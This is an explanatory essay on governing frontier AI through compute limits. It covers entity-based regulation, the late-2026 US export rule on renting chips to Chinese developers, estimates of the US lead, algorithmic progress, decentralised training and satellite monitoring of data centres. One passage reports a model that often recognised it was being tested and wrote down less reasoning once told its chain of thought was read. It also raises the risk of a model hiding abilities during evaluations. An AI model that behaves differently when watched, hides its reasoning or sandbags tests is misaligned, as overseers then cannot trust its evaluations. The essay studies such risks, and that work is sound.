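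In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than individual models. A law would apply to developers above a certain size, measured, for example, by annual spending on AI research and development. Training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities, and some risks come from how a company behaves across all its work, such as how well it protects its secrets or how it uses AI internally. Under such a law, Alder would have the same duties whether it trained one huge model or ten smaller ones, and a university that trained one unusually large model would have none.

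A law of this kind determines which companies officials supervise, but not when a company must stop. Amodei's plan would regulate only frontier companies and also set thresholds for their models. Either approach could miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

### The case for limiting compute anyway

Supporters of compute limits can accept that capability is what matters and still argue against regulating it directly, mainly because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. Alder could test unfinished versions during its 90-day run, but training after those tests might add new abilities. If the finished model turned out to be above the capability threshold, Alder's staff could already use it and thieves could steal it. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would have stopped Alder on the 29th day, even if nobody knew what the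 model could do.

The tests are also becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not have continued outside the tests. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. A model that hid an ability during tests could be wrongly rated below a capability threshold, but this would not change the number of operations its developer had used to train it.

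Companies can also game the rules. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily manipulate. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its own use. He also doubts that tests and audits would matter much unless failing them had consequences. Amodei answers that officials could block a model that failed, but they would still depend on the company's cooperation to test it properly.

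Embedded evaluators would help with this, because they could check whether a company runs its tests honestly. thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic says it has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but without that level of access outsiders cannot confirm the delay or either date. Tech Trenches believes that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in a filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk.

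A model's capability can't be seen from outside a data centre, so two sites that look identical could hold a harmless model and a dangerous one. A rule on how a company allocates its compute has the same weakness, but a cap on the total number of chips depends less on the company's own records.

Capability limits therefore suit a government that regulates its own companies and can send in evaluators. They are much less suitable for a treaty between rivals, unless each government lets the other's inspectors test its best models. At home, a government could also use compute to decide which training runs to watch and capability tests to decide which models to stop.

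## Restricting rivals' chips while leaving domestic developers free

The United States already limits the computing capacity of AI developers, but only those based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. President Trump's administration wants American developers to build as much as they can. On 19 November 2026, it extended its limits on Chinese developers to cover the chips they rent as well as the chips they buy.

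### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of this policy believe that whoever leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage. Better models would strengthen a country's armed forces and companies. If models also do more of the work of building their successors, the leader's models would improve faster than anyone else's, and a lead of a few months could become permanent. Supporters therefore consider it reckless to hold back American developers unless China accepts the same limits, and no treaty or inspection system exists to make sure that it does.

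The American advantage is greatest in compute. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. American export law also applies to advanced chips after they leave the country, so the US government can restrict a rival's compute without Beijing's consent or inspectors on Chinese soil. It still wants to sell chips to everyone else. In announcing the new rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, says the United States promotes the worldwide adoption of its technology for legitimate commercial purposes (BIS, 2026). Trump would rather have the data centres built in the United States, and has threatened to tax companies that build them abroad.

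People who want to slow AI down can also support restrictions on China's chips. A longer lead gives American developers more time to be careful, and in the AI Futures Project's scenario, China signs a treaty partly because it is behind. But people who want a slowdown disagree with the administration about leaving American developers free.

### From buying chips to renting them

BIS began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. A year later, it also banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not specify whether a Chinese company could rent the chips instead of buying them. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover the sale of cloud computing, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

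Chinese companies therefore seemed free to rent the chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's top ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to sell computing to China.

The interim rule of 16 November 2026 restricts these rentals. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips abroad needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 20 others, plus Macau.

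### What the threshold means in chips

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,830. With 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, but each number is twice as long, so the result is the same. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

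12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758

ChinaTalk rounds this to 760. TechCrunch gives a figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats.

A cluster of 760 H100s needs only about one megawatt. At 40% of its peak speed, it would take 38 days to perform 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow in one training run. At the same speed, a recent frontier run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips at one site for small experiments or a modest online service, but not nearly enough to train a frontier model.

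The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", so splitting a cluster among several buildings does not avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and run a separate job at each. If the operators linked the sites so that the company could train one model across them, their total would exceed the threshold.

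### Customers, suppliers and deadlines

A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters also counts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's introduction, which extends the requirement to customers from other countries if they train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. Read literally, this could cover a European AI company that rents a large cluster and has even one corporate customer in China.

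An exporter must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the duty continues after delivery. A data centre that already has its chips needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company.

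Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Ryan Fedasiuk, a think-tank researcher interviewed by Hindustan Times, says the four Asian countries were hubs for chips that Chinese developers rented or that were being sent on to China. He is less sure about Brazil, but suggests it may have been included because of its weak rules on disclosing who runs a business. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

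Data centres that already rented more than the threshold to companies from restricted countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for this period.

The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. Katten found that the rule's introduction appears to contradict this exemption by allowing operators serving recommender systems to continue for only 90 days without a licence.

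### A capacity limit for one group of developers

Suppose Alder, with its original 300,000 H100s, were a Chinese company renting them all at one site in Malaysia. Without a licence, the site could provide it with only about 760, a quarter of one percent. If Alder were American, it could rent the same chips there without limit. In practice, the rule is a capacity cap based on nationality, regardless of how safe Alder's models are or how it divides its chips between research and customers.

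The cap does not count chips that a Chinese developer owns in China. ChinaTalk notes that the rule also does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent a large cluster in Virginia. Officials can also raise the limit for any customer by granting a licence. They will decide case by case, and the rule does not list the factors they should consider.

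### How much compute China could lose

ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 consists of chips rented abroad. Its April estimate, made before it built a new model of Chinese compute, was more than a third. Because the rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips, they account for a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is only slightly more than xAI's Colossus 2 has at one site. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

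ChinaTalk estimates the rule's effect by calculating how much later China would reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops would lengthen the delay at the end of 2028 by a little over a month. If this relationship held throughout, stopping half the rentals would delay China by five or six months. The delay in the quality of Chinese models would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can learn from American developers.

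About half of the uncertainty in these results comes from not knowing how much of the rented compute the rule will cover. Officials know where to look, because about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Establishing what the tenants use it for is harder. The company that runs the two largest sites earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance depends on recommender systems, so a generous reading of the exemption could let tenants keep using much of this compute.

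### Doubts about enforcement

Fedasiuk and ChinaTalk think the rule's success depends on enforcement, and the government is divided. BIS's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule. A week later, according to ChinaTalk, Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over chips diverted to China.

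Companies have nevertheless begun to respond. ChinaTalk cites a report that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance and the search company Baidu because of another part of the rule, which tightens checks on chips made for Chinese designers. Before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. BIS declined to act on applications by ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their own data centres in Southeast Asia. Those chips would have added about as much compute as China rents in total.

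Intermediaries may be harder to control. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would buy 240,000 H100s, a fifth of the rented pool. The investigation has not established how many served Chinese customers. Chips that report their own location would not solve this problem, because a rented chip can stay in Malaysia while its user works in Beijing. The US government has therefore also threatened the countries involved. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

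A court might also reject part of the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to support the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rentals. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now also claims that its 2023 rule already covered exports to data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and invites companies that broke the rule to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls this claim significant but contestable. A company that had relied on the government's earlier advice would have reason to contest it.

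### Whether limits at home would give China the lead

The case for leaving American developers free depends on how fast Chinese developers would advance if American ones slowed down. If Chinese developers kept the same pace, a slowdown longer than the American lead would put them in front. But their pace depends partly on American developers, and ChinaTalk argues that they would slow down too.

Epoch AI compared public releases and found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Most other estimates are similar. Release dates probably understate the gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months to account for this.

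The Institute for Progress instead started from compute. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it calculated that 16 times as much compute should give American developers a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, based partly on experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek with its R1 model, that China recovers about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The remaining gap of 6.5 months is close to Epoch AI's figure of seven. ChinaTalk therefore puts China six to seven months behind today, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

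These two methods agree less well if the true gap is nine months, and there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following, because distillation is only one of the advantages. Later developers can also buy the same training data for much less, copy methods that others have already tested, and learn of promising ideas through published research or gossip.

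The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. It shows no calculation. MIRI's 2025 estimate was only about six months for the nearest Chinese company. Catching up might take less than a year partly because American companies would probably keep selling their existing models during a halt, and Chinese developers could keep learning from those models until they had nearly caught up.

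Even a six-month lead could help a government that wanted time to test models or negotiate, but it could use the lead only once. The AI Futures Project responds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Its greater compute would help, but its developers would then face the same dangers with less time to deal with them. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the group supposes a 75% chance that AI takes over if developers go through the most dangerous stage at full speed, and about 40% if the United States regulates them while staying ahead of China.

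### Why halving compute would not halve the lead

Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that loses half its compute loses less than half its lead. On the Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months. Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so each doubling is worth a quarter of that, or 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

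The table uses this formula to show how cuts in American research compute would change the lead. It assumes that both countries devote the same share of their compute to research today and that China makes no cuts. The last column also assumes that Chinese developers would still make up half the lead by following.

| American research compute | Ratio to China's | Lead if China could not follow | Lead if following recovers half |
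|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by 50% | 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut by 75% | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Cut by 84% | 2.5 | 4.3 months | 2.1 months |
| Cut by 94% | 1 | None | None |

If American developers halved their research compute, they would lose only a quarter of their lead. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety research would cut Alder's research compute by 84%, and a cut of that size would reduce the American lead by two-thirds. The lead would shrink gradually, because American developers would keep the models they had already trained. But the table supports ChinaTalk's reassurance only for moderate cuts. After a 94% cut, American developers would have no more research compute than their Chinese competitors.

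The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the November rule could help. If the rule stopped all of China's rentals, it would remove a third of the compute China can use for frontier training. The American advantage in compute would then rise from 16-fold to 24-fold, and the lead would grow by about two months. That would offset more than half of the lead American developers would lose by halving their research compute, so restricting China's chips can complement limits on research at home.

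A rule that only delayed releases might not reduce the American lead. If American companies kept each model internal for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from it. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap would probably stay the same and might widen.

### What could make these estimates wrong

Better Chinese chips would shrink the lead directly. By the same formula, China would gain more than three months if it doubled its compute while American compute stayed the same. The November rule is meant to block one route to this by narrowing the ways chipmakers can certify that chips made for Chinese designers need no licence. ChinaTalk did not try to estimate the effect. If Chinese factories became able to supply large clusters, the limit on rentals would matter much less.

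Smuggling would have the same effect but be harder to notice. An analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those developers could only rent or smuggle. If many of these chips were in China, estimates of Chinese compute, and of how much the rule leaves China, would be too low.

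Theft could quickly erase most of the American lead. A developer that stole the weights of the best American model would not have to train it, though it would still need many chips to run it for large numbers of users. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies' security is far from good enough to stop a determined government. It argues that racing ahead could therefore give China the most powerful models almost as soon as they exist, whereas slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most. ChinaTalk says that cutting off rented chips may give Chinese developers more reason to steal.

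China could also become less dependent on American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use the model for programming can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. If the safeguards worked, China would fall further behind at first, but a later slowdown in the United States would slow China less, because its developers would already be working without much American help.

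Independent Chinese progress would matter even more, but ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers are better at finding efficient methods. American developers can run more experiments, and useful Chinese discoveries spread to the United States. If this changed, Chinese models might start to catch up even while American developers worked at full speed. The US government could watch for this as long as Chinese developers kept releasing their best models publicly.

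## How much a compute cap would slow AI, and for how long

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit on compute. The faster methods and data improve, the sooner developers can reach a dangerous capability without exceeding the limit. Published central estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from threefold to sixtyfold.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

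The figure of three comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: Amodei's guess of about four, and an estimate of about three based on the falling price of running models.

Newer studies include more recent models and give higher figures. Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests and gave each model a single capability number. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute, F, in this way:

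capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family differ in size but share their methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

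e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is based on only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone would give a factor of four, while the Llama 3.1 family alone would give a factor of 20.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Scher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. As a check, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model did better on the tests with about a tenth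 of the compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall over a year.

This method follows the models that appear to have used the least compute, so a few underestimates of compute can make progress look too fast. The trend line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year at one score and by only a factor of two at another. One commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the high figures. When Scher removed both, the average yearly factor fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. Companies may also train newer models with the tests in mind, which would make them look more capable than they are.

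The table compares the main estimates. Some of the ranges are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals and some show how far the results varied with the method, so their widths are not strictly comparable.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, main result | The most capable models at each date | 6× | 1–50× |
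| Ho and colleagues, alternative | The models with the best methods at each date | 9× | 3–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, appendix | The cheapest models at each capability | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, median and average | The cheapest models at each capability, 2023 to 2025 | 16× and 60× | |
| Scher, overall expectation | Catching up with an existing capability | 20× | 2–200× |

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues use much the same method as Scher, but they consider it unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews all this work and guesses a factor of ten, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He thinks better data may explain more of that factor than better algorithms do.

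### Catching up with a known capability

Scher's figures are higher partly because they measure how fast developers catch up, and followers can copy tested methods and use distillation, as Chinese developers do. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Distillation can reduce the compute needed for an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself produce new capabilities, and a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from.

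Under a strict cap like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, developers could still learn from existing models and might catch up with them at something like Scher's rate. Once they had caught up, they would have no better models to copy and would probably advance at closer to the rate in Ho and colleagues' main result.

A milder cap might hold training runs at their present size. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods and data account for about 0.3 of this, and larger training runs for the rest. If research continued as before, progress at the frontier would slow to a little over half its current speed, and an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years instead of about two.

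### The lifetime of a fixed cap

Suppose a capability now needs R times as much compute as the cap allows, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of g every year. The cap keeps it out of reach for:

years = ln R ÷ ln g

| Yearly fall (g) | Capability needs 100 times the cap | Capability needs 1,000 times the cap | Time gained by making the cap ten times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
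| 6× | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 7 months |

A recent frontier run takes about 100 times MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If developers caught up at Scher's median rate, they could match today's best models within that limit in 1.7 years. A more advanced capability that would take 10^27 FLOP today is 1,000 times above the limit. Developers might cover the first factor of 100 in the same 1.7 years and the remaining factor of ten in another 1.3 years, at the slower frontier rate. The cap would then keep them from reaching that capability for three years.

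Tightening a cap gains less time than one might expect, because each tenfold cut adds the same number of months of delay, however strict the cap already is. Officials could instead lower the cap every year to keep pace with better methods. But if methods kept becoming six times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP after five years. A single H100 could perform that much computation in four days, so officials would have to monitor almost everyone who owned an AI chip.

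A rule that exempts anyone who spends less than a certain amount on chips would weaken faster than one that sets the limit in computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. With a threefold yearly gain from better methods, the combined gain is 3.9-fold a year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in 5.1 years instead of the 6.3 it would take with better methods alone.

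### Whether a cap also slows research

These lifetimes assume that research continues at its pre-cap pace. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap could reduce g as well. If the cap halved the speed of research, a sixfold yearly gain would become a 2.4-fold one (the square root of six), and every lifetime in the table would double.

Past research suggests that a cap would leave much algorithmic research possible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute the original researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations it took to train GPT-2. The researchers who invented the transformer used one machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations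 took almost no operations to develop, many of them because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers on successful ideas. Developers also use compute on ideas that fail, and on checking that the successful ones still work in large models. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median innovation in 2028 would need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A strict cap would therefore obstruct more research in the future than in the past, unless researchers found ways to work with fewer chips.

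Some ideas also take little compute to discover but save a lot of it only in large training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of language model. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued up to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would need over 20,000 times less, and most of that advantage would come from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. On this view, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from using a few old ones in larger training runs, and a cap that stopped runs from growing would also stop this benefit from increasing.

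The largest of these experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. Ho also observes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, built under hardware constraints, as evidence that even the strictest chip controls would not stop progress. But DeepSeek could learn from competitors with far more chips, and a worldwide cap would leave no such competitors.

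A compute cap would probably slow research but is unlikely to stop it, and the size of the slowdown is uncertain. Barnett (2026, *The Closing Window*) thinks governments would also need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Training one model across many sites

Decentralised training could also weaken a cap by letting developers combine sites that are each within the limit. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections several times a second, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before all the sites share and average their changes. Sharing every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent to a hundredth, and compression can reduce it further.

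The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes compute. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models this loss at 10% to 85% for most of the training runs considered. At the upper end, a developer would need almost seven times as many chips as at a single site. But if methods improve sixfold a year, about a year of progress would make up for that loss.

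*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The largest successful internet-based run so far was about 0.1% of frontier scale.

Large companies could go much further. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that they could split a ten-gigawatt run among ten one-gigawatt sites, so they wouldn't need to find all the power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines such a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

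A limit on each site would do little to restrain a company with many sites. If no site could exceed 100 MW, Alder could build ten and train one model across them. The American rule on rented chips addresses this by counting linked data centres together. With a cap on a company's total computing capacity, officials would not need to work out which sites are linked. A training-compute threshold also covers the whole run, provided officials know the run is happening.

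Small unregistered sites are a harder problem, partly because they are less visible from above. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors would have to rule out large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. Rahman concludes that developers could exceed MIRI's training limit using clusters too small to require registration, and recommends basing registration on memory as well as speed. Governments could also require registration of smaller clusters, but would then have to monitor many more owners.

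### Gains from running models

A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute a company uses to run a finished model. Reasoning models, for example, give better answers when they work on a problem for longer. According to one estimate in Ho's review, early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. A company could therefore get better results from a model trained within the legal limit by using more compute to run it.

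Companies could also use their models to do AI research. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a copy can run on a few. A company that can train such a model can therefore run thousands of copies. If the copies were good enough at AI research, they could find better methods without any training run above the threshold, and the threshold would become less effective faster.

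Ho estimates a roughly 15% chance that AI, if it automated its own research, would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 100,000 within a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap in compute would close in about seven months. He thinks a shortage of compute would more likely prevent such a rapid drop, because automated researchers would still need chips for experiments and large training runs.

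A capacity cap would make that shortage worse. Under a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, Alder could use all 300,000 of its chips to run AI researchers and small experiments, whereas a cap of 200,000 would leave it with a third fewer chips for all its work, including generating training data. The cap would weaken over time, because better methods also let companies run models on fewer chips. If efficiency in running models improved threefold a year, 200,000 chips could do nine times as much work after two years.

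### What happens when a cap ends

If companies keep buying chips while a threshold holds back their training runs, they can use all of those chips at once when it ends. Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how large the resulting surge could be. Larger training runs have added about 0.25 units of capability a year, which at k = 0.168 means that runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. Suppose a threshold keeps runs at the same size for three years, but companies buy enough chips to have sustained that growth. When the threshold ends, they can train with about 90 times as much compute:

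gain = 0.168 × ln 90 ≈ 0.76 units

This is as much as they had lost to the threshold over three years, and about 70% of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They could make it up in a single training run, so regulators and safety researchers might have months instead of years to adapt. In practice, companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger runs, although customer demand would give them a reason to keep buying.

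Under a threshold, new ideas would build up less than chips, because companies could use most of the ideas immediately in the models they were still allowed to train. Only ideas that need large runs would have to wait. After a complete halt to training, three years of better methods and data could add another 0.9 units. The combined jump would be about one and a half times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the ideas would not work in large models, and a halt would slow the research that produces them.

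A capacity cap would leave companies with fewer chips to put to use when it ended. They would have to order and install new ones and find the power to run them, which would spread the surge in computing over a longer period. But Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban begins. If they hid those chips from inspectors, they could use them during the ban as well as after it.

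Officials could also raise a limit gradually. If they let training runs grow no more than 4.5-fold a year, progress would return to roughly its former speed without a sudden jump. This works only if someone still has the authority to enforce the rising limit, and no one would if a treaty collapsed.

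## What satellites can measure at a known data centre

Officials who enforce a limit on compute need to know how much each developer has. At a data centre whose location is public, satellite images show when each building goes up and roughly how much power the site could use. The images do not show the chips, so estimating compute also requires knowing or guessing which chips the owner installed. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, whose database covers 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

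### Optical, thermal and radar images

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, and their images look like ordinary photographs taken from above. Their detail depends on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can identify a very large data centre's main equipment at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but needs a resolution finer than 30 centimetres to make out the small fans on some cooling units.

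Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images every few days, with pixels ten metres wide. The images show cleared land and new roofs, but a large cooling fan, 5.5 metres across, is only about half a pixel wide. Epoch AI therefore uses them to follow construction and buys sharper images to count equipment. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Cloud and smoke can hide the site, and in a rainy region several passes in a row may produce no useful images.

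Thermal infrared imaging records the heat that objects give off, by day or night. The sharpest commercial thermal images have pixels 3.5 metres wide, each covering as much ground as 136 pixels in an optical image with 30-centimetre pixels. An analyst might see that a row of cooling units is warm but could not count the fans. Thick cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light.

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Radar can show new structures and large changes to a site, but not whether equipment is warm. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider optical and radar images most useful while someone is building or servicing a facility. At a data centre on land, radar could confirm that work continued through a cloudy season.

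Neither the United States nor China would have to rely on the other for images. *Gold Rush* (Bingen, Gauthier and Chang, 2024) ranked the world's commercial remote-sensing satellites in 11 categories. Chinese systems came first in five and American ones in four.

### From cooling equipment to power

Epoch AI's researchers look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then count and measure the cooling units. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power the computers can draw.

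To estimate the capacity of one unit, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. It worked out how capacity varies with the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Two formulas give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × ratio of total power to IT power at peak

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. The ratio in the second formula is normally 1.2 or 1.4, depending on the company.

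At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. This close match supports the estimate of cooling capacity, but it doesn't test whether IT power can be inferred from that capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building at the site an IT power of 79 MW, so the towers appear to have far more capacity than the computers need. The owner could use such spare capacity to add computers without adding cooling.

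Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts of power, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

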